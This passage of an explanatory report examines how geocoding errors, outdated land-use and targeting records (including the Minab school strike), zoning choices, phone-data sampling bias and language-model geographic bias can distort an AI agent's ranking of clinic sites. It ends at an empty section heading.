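| HERE | 99.1% | 85.1% | 14.0% |
| OpenCage | 98.4% | 68.2% | 30.2% |
| Pelias | 96.6% | 67.8% | 28.8% |
| Nominatim | 68.2% | 55.6% | 12.6% |

OpenCage and Google have almost the same match rate, but OpenCage returned more than twice as many positions in the wrong cell. Nominatim, a free geocoder that uses the volunteer-made OpenStreetMap, has by far the lowest match rate, but it produced fewer wrong positions than OpenCage because it often returned nothing. It requires every word in the query to match, so it failed on a British address that gave the country as "Großbritannien". An analyst can see a missing result and look up the address by hand.

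These figures are approximate because they depend on grid cells. A point 20 m off can count as wrong if it falls across a cell edge, while one several hundred metres off can count as right if it stays in the same cell. Most of Google's misses were fairly local, since 98.6% of its answers were in the right cell of a much coarser grid, but that grid is accurate only to about 20 km, which is not precise enough for a 400 m rule.

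*Geocoding of trees from street addresses and street-level images* (2020) reports that Google's geocoder could not place 2.1% of the addresses in a tree inventory and was off by more than 50 m for 23.0%.

Padilla's test had unusually good reference positions, which came from a food programme that delivered to homes in and around Bayamón, Puerto Rico, in 2020. Workers recorded a satellite position at each successful delivery, which gave 24,501 distinct points. Padilla used a geocoder to find the address at each point, then used the same geocoder to convert that address back into a position. If both steps work, the second position should be close to the first. Padilla calls the distance between them the round-trip offset.

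| | Google | HERE | Nominatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points resolved to a street address | 54.0% | 80.5% | 76.4% |
| Median offset | 49.2 m | 13.6 m | 12.2 m |
| Offset under 50 m | 50.6% | 91.2% | 95.3% |
| Offset over 2 km | 10.0% | 0.5% | 0.04% |

The last three rows cover only the points that each geocoder resolved. Google returned 1,322 results that were more than 2 km off, none with an error signal. Across the three services, 30 results were more than 10 km off, and all 30 had the service's highest precision label. Twenty were Google results for which the address named the wrong municipality, and ten were HERE results for which the address belonged to a business or landmark. The largest offset was 107 km.

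A large offset shows that something is wrong, but not whether Google chose the wrong address for the point or placed a correct address badly. An organisation that starts with correct addresses makes only placement errors, so its error rate would probably differ from 10.0%. A small offset does not prove that the address is right, since a neighbour's address a few metres away would also give a small offset.

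Padilla's claim that correct and wrong results form two clearly separate groups holds only for the extreme cases. In between, 39.4% of Google's results had offsets of 50 m to 2 km, a range that includes a clinic's 400 m limit.

Nominatim did best in Puerto Rico and worst on Gaere and von Wangenheim's addresses from the web. This is partly because volunteers mapped the island in detail after Hurricane María in 2017, and because Google's system is designed for ordinary street numbers, while many Puerto Rican addresses use lot codes within a housing development. The tests also differed, since Padilla gave each geocoder an address it had generated itself, without the misspellings and foreign words that cause Nominatim to fail. A city therefore learns little from a geocoder's results elsewhere and would do better to test it on a sample of its own addresses.

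Missing results can distort a clinic ranking too. None of the three geocoders found a street address for 18.4% of rural points in Puerto Rico, compared with 1.4% of urban points. An analysis that drops unmatched addresses would mostly drop rural residents, who may well live farthest from care.

### Points near a boundary

How much a positional error matters depends on the analysis. *Toward building next-generation Geocoding systems* (2025), a systematic review, cites cancer risk assessments that need errors below 50 m and a study of exposure to industrial pollution that could tolerate 1,500 m. It also notes that errors matter most for places close to a boundary, such as the edge of a flood zone.

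A simple formula gives the risk. Let *d* be a point's distance from a straight boundary, and σ the standard deviation of its positional error, measured across the boundary. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, then:

chance of the wrong side = Φ(−*d*/σ)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. With σ = 30 m, the chances are:

| Distance from boundary | Chance of the wrong side |
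|---|---|
| 0 m | 50% |
| 15 m | 31% |
| 30 m | 16% |
| 60 m | 2% |

A parcel 15 m outside the flood zone would therefore have almost a one-in-three chance of appearing inside it.

To use the formula, a city needs a value for σ. If errors are equally likely in all directions and follow a normal distribution, σ is the median error divided by 1.18. Padilla's median offsets would give a σ of about 10 m for Nominatim and 42 m for Google. At 15 m from the boundary, the chance of placing a point on the wrong side would be about 7% with Nominatim and 36% with Google. These figures are only illustrations, because a round-trip offset combines errors from two steps.

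The flood line also has an error. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, so standard deviations of 30 m for the point and 40 m for the flood line combine to 50 m. For a parcel plotted 60 m from the line, the chance that it is actually on the other side rises from 2%, counting only the point's error, to about 12%.

A datum error violates the assumption that errors centre on zero. If it shifts every point 100 m towards the flood zone, a parcel 60 m outside the zone will appear, on average, 40 m inside it. If the random error has a standard deviation of 30 m, the parcel has about a 91% chance of appearing on the wrong side of the boundary.

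Geocoding also produces far more very large errors than a normal distribution would. Google's mean offset in Puerto Rico was 555 m, more than ten times its median, because a minority of results were kilometres away. For a parcel 500 m from the boundary, the formula with σ = 30 m gives a practically zero chance that the geocoder places it on the wrong side. The real chance would depend almost entirely on how often the geocoder picks the wrong street or town.

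Totals can look right even when many individual results are wrong. Suppose a flood boundary runs for 10 km through a district with 2,000 addresses per square kilometre on both sides. With σ = 30 m, the formula implies that about 240 addresses inside the flood zone would appear outside it, and about 240 outside would appear inside. The count of addresses at risk would barely change, but about 480 households would get the wrong answer about their home.

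### Locating photographs

Some agents can also work out where a photograph was taken, for instance a resident's picture of flood damage with no address. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, tested this in October for Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using publicly available evidence. They used 52 photos that had never appeared online, so no model could have found them on the web or seen them in training. Each model had to give one pair of coordinates. Anthropic had said in September that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities" at locating outdoor photos, based on a comparison with players of the online game GeoGuessr.

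Postma and Ramalho scored the general area and the exact spot separately. They scored the area with GeoGuessr's own system, which gives far more points to a guess 200 km away than to one 2,000 km away, but nearly the same points to guesses 500 m and 5 km away. They scored the exact spot on a logarithmic scale, where cutting the error from 5 km to 500 m counts as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km.

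Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the 52 photos within 25 km of the correct location, and several models placed at least ten within 1 km. Postma and Ramalho found a marked improvement on earlier models, and under some conditions the best new models narrowed down a location faster than a person could. None came close to finding the exact spot reliably.

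Even the stricter limit is loose for a location decision. A circle with a radius of 1 km covers about 3 km², which could include all 40 clinic parcels, and one with a radius of 25 km covers almost 2,000 km². The test used only 52 photos, which were deliberately difficult, so the success rate on a city's own pictures could be quite different. Refusals were rare. GeoSeer's fast model declined four photos and Mistral's model declined one, but the other models almost always gave coordinates, whether or not the photo had enough information to support them.

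### The raid on the wrong house

Early on 18 October 2017, an FBI team broke into a house in Atlanta, set off a flash-bang grenade and held the residents at gunpoint. The team had warrants for 3741 Landau Lane but was at 3756 Denville Trace, where Curtrina Martin lived with her seven-year-old son and her partner, Hilliard Toi Cliatt.

The team's leader, Lawrence Guerra, had visited the correct house a few days earlier. *Federal Tort Claims Act* (2025), a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, recounts that Guerra tried to drive by it again hours before the raid, but a personal navigation device led to Denville Trace instead. Guerra then used the same device to lead the team there. The drive-by could have exposed a wrong destination, but it relied on the same device and repeated the mistake.

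The agents missed a simple check, which was to compare the house number and street name in front of them with those on the warrant. In the Supreme Court's unanimous opinion in *Martin v. United States* (2025), Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the number was "visible on the mailbox at the end of the driveway". Reason's *Federal Courts Shrug at Potentially Lethal Wrong-Door Raids* (2025) quotes that passage and adds that the agents overlooked the street sign. They noticed a different car in the driveway but went ahead. They discovered the error only when one of them saw mail inside with the house's address on it.

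The Court let the family's lawsuit continue but did not decide whether the government must pay. It sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether an exception for officials' discretionary choices protects the government (Congressional Research Service, *Martin v. United States*, 2025).

Guerra stopped using the navigation device for raids and eventually threw it away, so nobody can tell whether it stored the wrong location for Landau Lane or someone entered the wrong destination. Reading the number on the mailbox would have revealed either error.

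## Outdated records of what stands at a place

An analysis can find the right building and still be wrong about what it is, because the building's use has changed since someone last recorded it. Better geocoding cannot fix this error, since the coordinates are correct. The FBI team in Atlanta, by contrast, had the right address but went to the wrong house.

### Four dates behind one map

If the city's land-use register lists one of the 40 clinic parcels as vacant but a block of flats now stands there, four dates matter.

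| Date of | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| The image | An aircraft photographed the empty parcel | June 2022 |
| The entry | A clerk used the photograph to record the parcel as vacant | January 2023 |
| The event | A builder started work on the flats | March 2024 |
| The analysis | The agent ranked the parcels | December 2026 |

The official receives a map dated December 2026, but its description of this parcel is four and a half years old. The date of the entry can also mislead. If the builder had started in October 2022, the entry would have been wrong on the day the clerk made it, even though construction had already begun by then. A record's age is therefore the time since anyone last observed the place, here since the date of the photograph.

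### How combined layers hide the oldest date

When an agent runs a spatial join on land use, bus stop and population data, the software writes a new file with the date of the join. The join copies only the columns the agent requests, so the new file loses the observation date unless the agent includes it.

A layer's "last updated" date may be of little use, because it often marks the latest edit to any of the layer's records. If a clerk corrected one parcel yesterday, the whole layer has yesterday's date, including parcels that nobody has looked at for ten years. The satellite picture behind a web map is often a patchwork of images from different dates, and an old label on top of a recent image can look equally recent.

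The clinic ranking might use last month's bus stops and last year's population counts, but its data on whether the parcel is free still dates from June 2022. A single date on the map cannot show these differences, so the report would have to give the date of the oldest observation used in each test.

Military software combines layers in a similar way. The US armed forces plan strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. Defense One (2026) reports that Maven cross-references public information with closed sources, such as the databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), to identify possible targets. A target on the screen can therefore combine information from the same morning with a classification made many years earlier.

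### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 100 children. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times article republished by the Oman Observer, reports the preliminary findings of a US military inquiry. According to these findings, officers at Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that labelled the school building as a military target. Satellite images and videos indicate a precision strike, so the error seems to have been in the label, not the position.

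The label was once correct, because the building was part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base until a fence separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. Later satellite images show that nearby watchtowers were gone, three public entrances had opened and a sports field had appeared on the asphalt. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* (2026) found the dividing wall in an image from mid-2015 and painted murals in one from 2018. An image from December 2025 appears to show people gathered in the schoolyard.

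A US intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

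Reviewers examined the building several times, but nobody updated the database. US senator Kaine (2026) wrote to the defence secretary in July that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst raised concerns. Such a review can make an old record look newer by giving it a recent review date without any new observation of the place.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery in use was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall and murals were already there. Newer images would have helped, but the old ones may have shown a school.

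Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), reports for CNN that senior commanders bypassed alerts in critical databases that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said they did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets, and analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

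Two further checks might have caught the error. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify the target with newer imagery or data from the agency that handles satellite pictures. A second, optional check, called target vetting, tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

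The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the office that updated them, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the office's staff, and the updates stopped.

### What is official and what is anonymous

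Most of what the public knows about the databases and reviews comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The evidence that the site's use had changed is stronger, because several news organisations checked this against satellite images.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. President Trump told reporters, "I don't think it was us." The investigating officer submitted a first report in April, according to members of Congress. In October, DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold the officer's report until after the November elections. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released it.

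Casualty counts differ too. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. The Iranian Red Crescent gave a total of 175. The Associated Press reports Iranian state media's figure of 168 as the total number of deaths, but Cohen reports it as the number of children killed, in addition to 14 adults.

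### Accounts of the role of AI

In March, officials mostly blamed people. Those who spoke to the New York Times described a common human error and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) gives a similar account from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They thought the base had probably come from a list of fixed targets that analysts had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets.

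Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. That may be true of a system instructed to make those checks, but the argument doesn't necessarily apply to one that accepts the database's label without checking it.

Reports in September described a larger role for AI. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) draws on Bloomberg's interviews with officials who knew the inquiry's findings. The officials described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) mentions only AI as a cause, but the article's summary also lists outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian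 harm.

Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the US reports. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. The wrong label could have come from an old human record, and staff could later have assumed that Maven would catch it. That assumption resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. The difference is that the staff may have been relying on a check that the machine never ran. Without the report, it is hard to tell how much this assumption contributed.

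Speed probably made every check harder. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

The same kind of failure can occur without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens.

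### Changes at Central Command

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) is the fullest available account of what has changed since the strike, though it is second-hand and draws partly on Bloomberg. It reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

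There seem to be no published tests of how many outdated entries the new version catches or how often it raises false alarms. Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases by itself, so if it flags a building and an analyst removes the target from one strike plan, the old label can remain in the database for the next plan.

### The collapsed bridge in Hickory

Philip Paxson died in September 2022 when he drove off a collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina, on his way home at night. The bridge had collapsed nine years earlier, and the site had no barriers or warning signs. His family sued Google in 2023, alleging that Google Maps had directed him over the bridge.

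According to the lawsuit, another resident reported the collapse in 2020 through the app's "suggest an edit" function and received an email confirming that Google was reviewing the suggestion. Google expressed sympathy and said it aimed to provide accurate routes. The missing barriers were a separate failure, but if the allegations are true, Google had the correction for about two years without acting on it.

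### A maximum age for each layer

An organisation can set a maximum age for each layer and have software compare it with the date of observation. The limit should depend on how fast the layer changes. If a constant fraction *r* of the correct records goes out of date per year, then after *t* years:

share out of date = 1 − e^(−*rt*)

That share stays below a limit *q* only while the layer's age is below −ln(1 − *q*)/*r*. This table uses invented rates and a limit of 5%.

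| Layer | Yearly rate of change | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|
| Bus stops | 5% | 1.0 years |
| Land use | 2% | 2.6 years |
| Ground height | 0.2% | 26 years |

A city can estimate how quickly records go out of date by visiting a sample of places. If 12 of 200 three-year-old records are wrong, the rate is about 2% a year. The risk is higher when a parcel's result depends on several layers. If it depends on one record from each of these three layers, all at their maximum age, the chance that at least one is out of date is about 14%, assuming the changes are independent.

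A single rate fits some cities badly, because a new housing district can change more in a year than the old centre does in twenty. Stricter limits for fast-growing districts would help. The acceptable share of outdated records also depends on how much harm an error can do. A 5% limit might suit a first list of clinic sites that someone will visit, but on a list of 1,000 military targets it would allow about 50 outdated entries.

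People can ignore an age limit that only triggers a warning, as CNN's sources say commanders did before the strike on Minab. Software could instead withhold an old record until someone adds a newer observation, with its date and source. Clicking "reviewed" should not reset the record's age. But if most of a database is too old, a strict block would stop almost all work when people are most hurried. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer, told Reuters that the lesson was to review target lists periodically and more closely.

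### Comparing dated images

Reviewers can also compare an old image with a new one to find changes in walls, entrances, roads and buildings. Software can align the two and mark the differences. The software works best with images from the same season and time of day, because it otherwise marks differences in shadows and leaves as changes.

According to Albergotti, the US military normally has people review targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send an image for analysis by such software if they notice an anomaly. It is unclear whether anyone requested this analysis for Minab. The process depends on a person first suspecting a problem, and Albergotti's sources thought that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. Running the comparison on every old record would avoid this weakness, but someone would have to deal with the false alarms.

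When a recent image is compared with an earlier one, the earlier image should be the one used for the original classification. Comparing Minab in 2026 with Minab in 2019 might have shown very little, because the wall and the murals were already there in 2019. A comparison with 2013 would have shown the new wall and entrances.

Some changes are invisible from above. If a charity turns a warehouse into a clinic, the roof may look exactly as it did before.

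### Searching independent public sources

A web search may reveal more about a change of use like that than satellite imagery. In Minab, Reuters found the school's website, with dozens of photographs of pupils, and a local business listing that showed a sign reading "Girls School" in the alley. An archived page placed the school right beside the base, giving its address as "behind Asef Brigade", a missile unit.

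The Decoder mentions a proposal to automate such searches by comparing targets with services like Google Maps and sending any conflict to a person. A city could do the same for its 40 parcels, comparing them with business listings and building permits. The permit for the flats, for example, would conflict with the "vacant" entry in the land-use register.

The sources must be independent of the record under test. If two web maps both copied the city's register, their agreement with it adds no evidence. Public listings can also be out of date, and a shop may stay on a map for years after it closes, so when sources conflict, somebody still has to find out which is right. Finding nothing about a place is even weaker evidence of an error, because many small schools and clinics have no website.

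### A route for corrections

Somebody had already found the error in Minab and, if the lawsuit is accurate, in Hickory. Kaine's letter asks what formal procedures analysts have for reporting a concern about a target, and what procedures then lead to a new review.

A workable way to report errors would attach each report to the disputed record, so that anyone who opens the record sees the objection while it is still unresolved. A named person would have to accept or reject the report by a deadline and give a reason. The organisation would also have to notify everyone who holds a copy of the record, since old copies can stay in use for years, as they did with MaxMind's default location in Kansas.

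The clinic agent also needs such a route. If it finds the flats and only drops the parcel from its own ranking, the next agent will read "vacant" again. Letting the clinic agent overwrite the register would be risky, because a mistaken correction would spread to every later analysis. It could instead propose a correction, attach the dated image and the building permit, and leave the decision to the clerk who maintains the register.

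## Zones, catchments and samples that change the ranking

The ranking of parcels depends on how the agent groups residents into areas, how it decides which residents a parcel could serve, and which people its data include. A different choice on any of these can put a different parcel first, even if every record in the clinic analysis is correct and current and the agent measures every distance in true metres.

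### The modifiable areal unit problem

In a hypothetical row of eight city blocks, the number of residents who need a clinic is 10, 2, 2, 10, 10, 2, 2 and 10. If the agent pairs the blocks starting with the first, it gets four zones of 12, all tied. If it starts with the second, it gets zones of 4, 20 and 4, with a single block of 10 left over at each end. The middle zone now ranks first, though only the zone boundaries have changed.

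The modifiable areal unit problem is the change in a result when an analyst groups the same data into different zones. The example shows the zoning effect, where only the boundaries move. The scale effect comes from making the zones larger or smaller. If the agent merges the blocks into two zones of four, each zone has a demand of 24 and the differences disappear.

The middle zone's lead also depends on ranking by totals. It has 10 residents in need per block, as do the two end blocks, so ranking by density would give a three-way tie.

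Both pairings are valid, but the second shows that two blocks with high demand are next to each other, so one clinic could serve both. An agent with data for single blocks can find them from any starting point by adding up the demand in every pair of neighbouring blocks, which gives 12, 4, 12, 20, 12, 4 and 12. Often it won't have such data, because statistical offices publish many figures only as totals for fixed zones to protect people's privacy.

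Even a simple average can change with the choice of zones. In *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, Wong (2004) gives the example of Washington, D.C., where about 69% of residents were non-white. The non-white share averaged 72% across the city's 188 census tracts but 56% across its 27 ZIP code areas. These averages give a nearly empty zone the same weight as a crowded one. Weighting by population would correct the citywide figure, but it would not settle whether an agent should rank tracts or ZIP codes.

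### The Iowa experiment

The geographers Openshaw and Taylor named the problem in 1979. They compared the share of votes for the Republican presidential candidate with the share of older residents across Iowa's 99 counties. The correlation, which measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.3466. In 10,000 runs, they then merged the counties at random into fewer, larger zones and recalculated the correlation each time. The results varied more widely when there were fewer zones.

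A thesis chapter, *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, repeats the exercise with artificial data that have the same starting correlation and county layout. In one of its most extreme cases, 1,000 random groupings into 45 zones gave correlations from 0.15 to 0.49. With ten zones, they ranged from −0.76 to 0.90. Two analysts using different ten-zone maps could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same county data.

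A site search sometimes uses one quantity in place of another, such as the share of older residents when a city has no data on illness. The evidence that age predicts illness may hold only for the zones in which that relationship was measured.

A very small change of boundary can change a statistical result. Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, filled a grid of 100 by 100 cells with random values for three variables. They merged the cells into squares of 4 to 100 cells, then moved all the squares one cell east or south. When the values were unevenly distributed, one variable's estimated effect changed sign and statistical significance with the size and position of the squares. Another variable had a significant negative effect in the single cells but a significant positive effect in most of the groupings.

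Lee and his co-authors also compared population density with the Democratic share of the 2020 presidential vote within each US state. Across congressional districts, the correlation was almost perfectly negative in Idaho and almost perfectly positive in Minnesota. Idaho is a poor example because it has only two districts, and two points always lie on a straight line. Minnesota's result is more informative because it has eight districts.

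### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that an individual has the characteristics of the group or area they belong to. *Problems of Scale and Zoning* (Mennis, 2019) illustrates it with a map of five counties around Philadelphia, none of which was more than 12% Hispanic in 2010. A map of the much smaller census tracts shows that Hispanic residents were concentrated in the south of Chester County and the northeast of Philadelphia, with few in many other places. A reader who saw only the county map might assume they were spread thinly and evenly.

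Correlations can mislead in the same way. In 1950 the sociologist W. S. Robinson compared race and illiteracy in the United States and found a correlation of 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 for states and 0.946 for the country's large census divisions. Someone who saw only the last figure would think that race almost perfectly predicted whether a person could read.

In the clinic analysis, the fallacy could hide the people who need the clinic most. Suppose all 1,000 residents of one neighbourhood live 1.5 km from a clinic. In another, 800 residents live 0.5 km away and 200 live 4 km away, so the average is 1.2 km. Ranking by average distance puts the first neighbourhood ahead, but the 200 people with the longest journeys live in the second. Ranking by the number of residents more than 2 km from care would put the second ahead.

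Area totals limit what can be true of individuals. If 300 of a neighbourhood's 1,000 residents are over 75 and 400 have no car, the number of over-75s without a car must be between 0 and 300. That range is too wide for planning a clinic, and only data on individuals or households can narrow it much.

### Straight-line and travel-time catchments

A catchment is the area from which a site draws its users. The simplest version is a straight-line buffer around the site. A travel-time catchment instead includes everyone who can reach the site within a set number of minutes using streets, paths and public transport.

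Even without obstacles, a circular buffer covers more area than people can reach on foot along a regular grid of streets. The area within a walking distance *r* of the site is a diamond of 2*r*², while the buffer is a circle of π*r*². For 400 m, that is 0.32 km² against 0.50 km². If residents are evenly spread, the buffer counts 57% more people than live within a 400 m walk of the site.

An overestimate like this does not change a ranking if it is about the same for every parcel, but a barrier can change the ranking because it affects only some parcels. Suppose parcel A has 3,000 residents within 400 m and parcel B has 2,200, but a river separates 1,800 of the residents near A from the site. If the nearest bridge is 600 m upstream, someone who lives 200 m away on the other bank has to walk about 1,400 m. A then has at most 1,200 residents within a 400 m walk, and B should rank first if nothing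 blocks the way to it. A motorway with few crossings has the same effect.

Unlike a distance buffer, a travel-time catchment that depends on timetables needs a day, a departure time and a rule for waiting. If a bus ride takes 12 minutes and buses leave every half hour, a patient who arrives at the stop at random needs between 12 and 42 minutes, and 27 on average. That patient is inside a 30-minute catchment if the agent counts only the ride or adds the average wait, but outside it if the agent adds the longest wait. After the last bus has left, the patient is also outside the catchment.

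A travel-time map also needs a walking speed. Walking 400 m takes just under five minutes at 5 km/h but eight minutes at 3 km/h, which may be closer to a frail patient's pace. The map can also be worse than a buffer if the street data lack footpaths, because it will leave out people who can easily walk to the site.

After drawing a catchment, the agent must count the people inside it, but the catchment's edge will cut through census zones. The usual shortcut, areal weighting, assumes residents are evenly spread within each zone. If a catchment covers 30% of a zone with 1,000 residents, the agent adds 300 people. If the rest of the zone is a park, the right number is 1,000. Mennis describes a refinement called dasymetric mapping, which uses other data, such as satellite images, to work out where in the zone people live.

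### Who is missing from phone-location data

Many site searches estimate demand from smartphone location data. Companies buy location records from apps, count the phones at each shop, park or clinic, and sell the counts as foot traffic data. The counts cover only people who own a smartphone, carry it, and use an app that shares its location. In 2019, 96% of Americans aged 18 to 29 owned a smartphone, compared with 53% of those over 65.

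During the COVID-19 pandemic, US health authorities and several cities relied on such counts from the company SafeGraph, which covered about 47 million devices. SafeGraph had tested its data for bias. It assigned each phone to the area where it spent most nights, assumed that phone owners there had the same mix of races and incomes as the residents, and compared the national totals with the census. The test could not show whether the phones in an area belonged to typical residents, or whether the counts were right for any particular building.

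Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, tested phone counts at individual places against voter records. Records from North Carolina's 2018 general election show who voted in person and give each voter's age and, usually, race. The team matched 539,607 voters to 558 polling places, leaving out schools because their ordinary traffic was too hard to estimate. For each place, they took the phone count on election day and subtracted the average of the day before and the day after. They then divided the result by the number of voters to get the coverage, the share of visits that the phone data captured.

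Coverage was lower where more voters were over 65 and where more were non-white. The correlations were weak (−0.14 for age and −0.11 for race), but when the team repeated the calculation for 40 ordinary weekdays, none showed as strong a negative relationship as election day. This makes chance or the choice of building a less likely explanation.

Coston and her co-authors then asked what would happen if a government distributed something like masks in proportion to the phone counts. They divided the polling places into four groups by the voters' age and race.

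| Voters at the polling place | Share of supplies by phone count | Share by actual voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, more white | 33% | 25% | +33% |
| Younger, more non-white | 33% | 35% | −5% |
| Older, more white | 19% | 18% | +9% |
| Older, more non-white | 13% | 21% | −37% |

The places with older and more non-white voters, two groups at higher risk from COVID-19, would have received over a third less than they should have. Among places with the same phone-based rank, each extra percentage point of voters over 65 was also associated with a drop of about five positions, out of 558, relative to the ranking by actual turnout.

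This was a calculation about a hypothetical policy, and the election was eight years ago, so the percentages may not apply to the data on sale now. The result describes places, and Coston's team warn that reading it as a finding about individuals would be an ecological fallacy. Older voters may have had fewer phones, or their polling places may have been in rural areas with poor reception. Either way, the counts at those places would be too low, which matters more to a city choosing a site than the cause does.

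Phone counts were also very noisy. Among polling places where SafeGraph recorded about 20 extra phones, actual turnout ranged from roughly 300 to 2,300. A difference of a few phones between two clinic sites is therefore weak evidence of which is busier.

A city can run a similar audit wherever it has a true count of visitors, such as ticket sales at a swimming pool or entries at a library. It would need several places with different kinds of visitors, because counts from one library cannot show whether coverage varies with age.

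### Geographic bias in language models

An agent can also introduce bias without a biased dataset if it asks a language model to rate places directly. Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, tested this in November on six decision models, which are language models that choose from a fixed list of answers and give each a probability. The models rated 2,000 populated places around the world from 0.0 to 9.9. The topics included some with a true value, such as temperature and population density, and five without one: the residents' intelligence, attractiveness, likability, morality and work ethic.

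On those five topics, an unbiased model would rate every place the same or at random. All six models gave lower ratings to places with higher infant mortality, the study's only measure of poor living conditions.

A model with a low bias score can still rank places in a biased order. The study's score multiplies the correlation between ratings and infant mortality by the spread of the ratings, then reduces the result if the model refuses to answer. GPT-6 Luna's bias score for intelligence was near zero because it rated almost every place about 5.0, but the small differences between its ratings still followed infant mortality. If an agent sorts places by such ratings, a gap of 0.01 determines the order just as a gap of 3 would.

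A city is more likely to ask an agent to rate each neighbourhood's "potential" or "quality" than its residents' morality, but a model could answer with similar associations. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024), which introduced this rating test, found signs of this in more ordinary requests, where the frequency with which models mentioned a country correlated with its infant survival rate at 0.56. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) made ten older models choose between regions in 100 neutral questions. Bias scores ranged from 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 9.5 for GPT-3.5, and the most biased models kept choosing a region even when the question stated that the options were equal. None of these studies tested a ranking of sites within one city, where the differences between places are smaller.

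Image classification errors also had a geographic pattern. On everyday photographs, the four open models in *Seeing Is Locating* were right 63% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for an older classifier trained for the task, but their errors were three to five times more clustered in particular areas. If a model misreads the buildings in one district, it can move every parcel there down the list, and you can't see this from its overall accuracy.

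### How the wording of a request affects the result

Identifying places by name instead of coordinates can also change the ranking. When Wongso's team gave the models only coordinates, five of the six ranked places poorly by population density, night-time lights and built-up area, with correlations of 0.40 or less with the true order. With place names, all six had correlations between 0.69 and 0.87. But GPT-6 Luna's correlation for infant mortality fell from 0.71 with coordinates to 0.59 with names.

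A request can also determine the zones, often without the user noticing. An agent asked "Which neighbourhoods have the worst access to care?" could rank postcodes, census tracts or grid squares. Subramanian and Jain (2026), in *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS*, reviewed research up to January 2026 and found no study of how a prompt's wording affects results through the scale or zones it specifies. They expect the effect to be material, but their example, a hotspot ranking that changes with the census unit, is hypothetical.

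The effect is still likely, because an agent can choose the zones itself and report only the result. In a 1996 passage quoted in *Designing Zoning Systems for representation of socio-economic data*, Openshaw warned that GIS had made it trivial for users to pick their own zones and that this would produce an even wider range of results. Subramanian and Jain would require every output to state its zones and scale, and important outputs to include results for at least one alternative.

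### Testing whether the top sites survive

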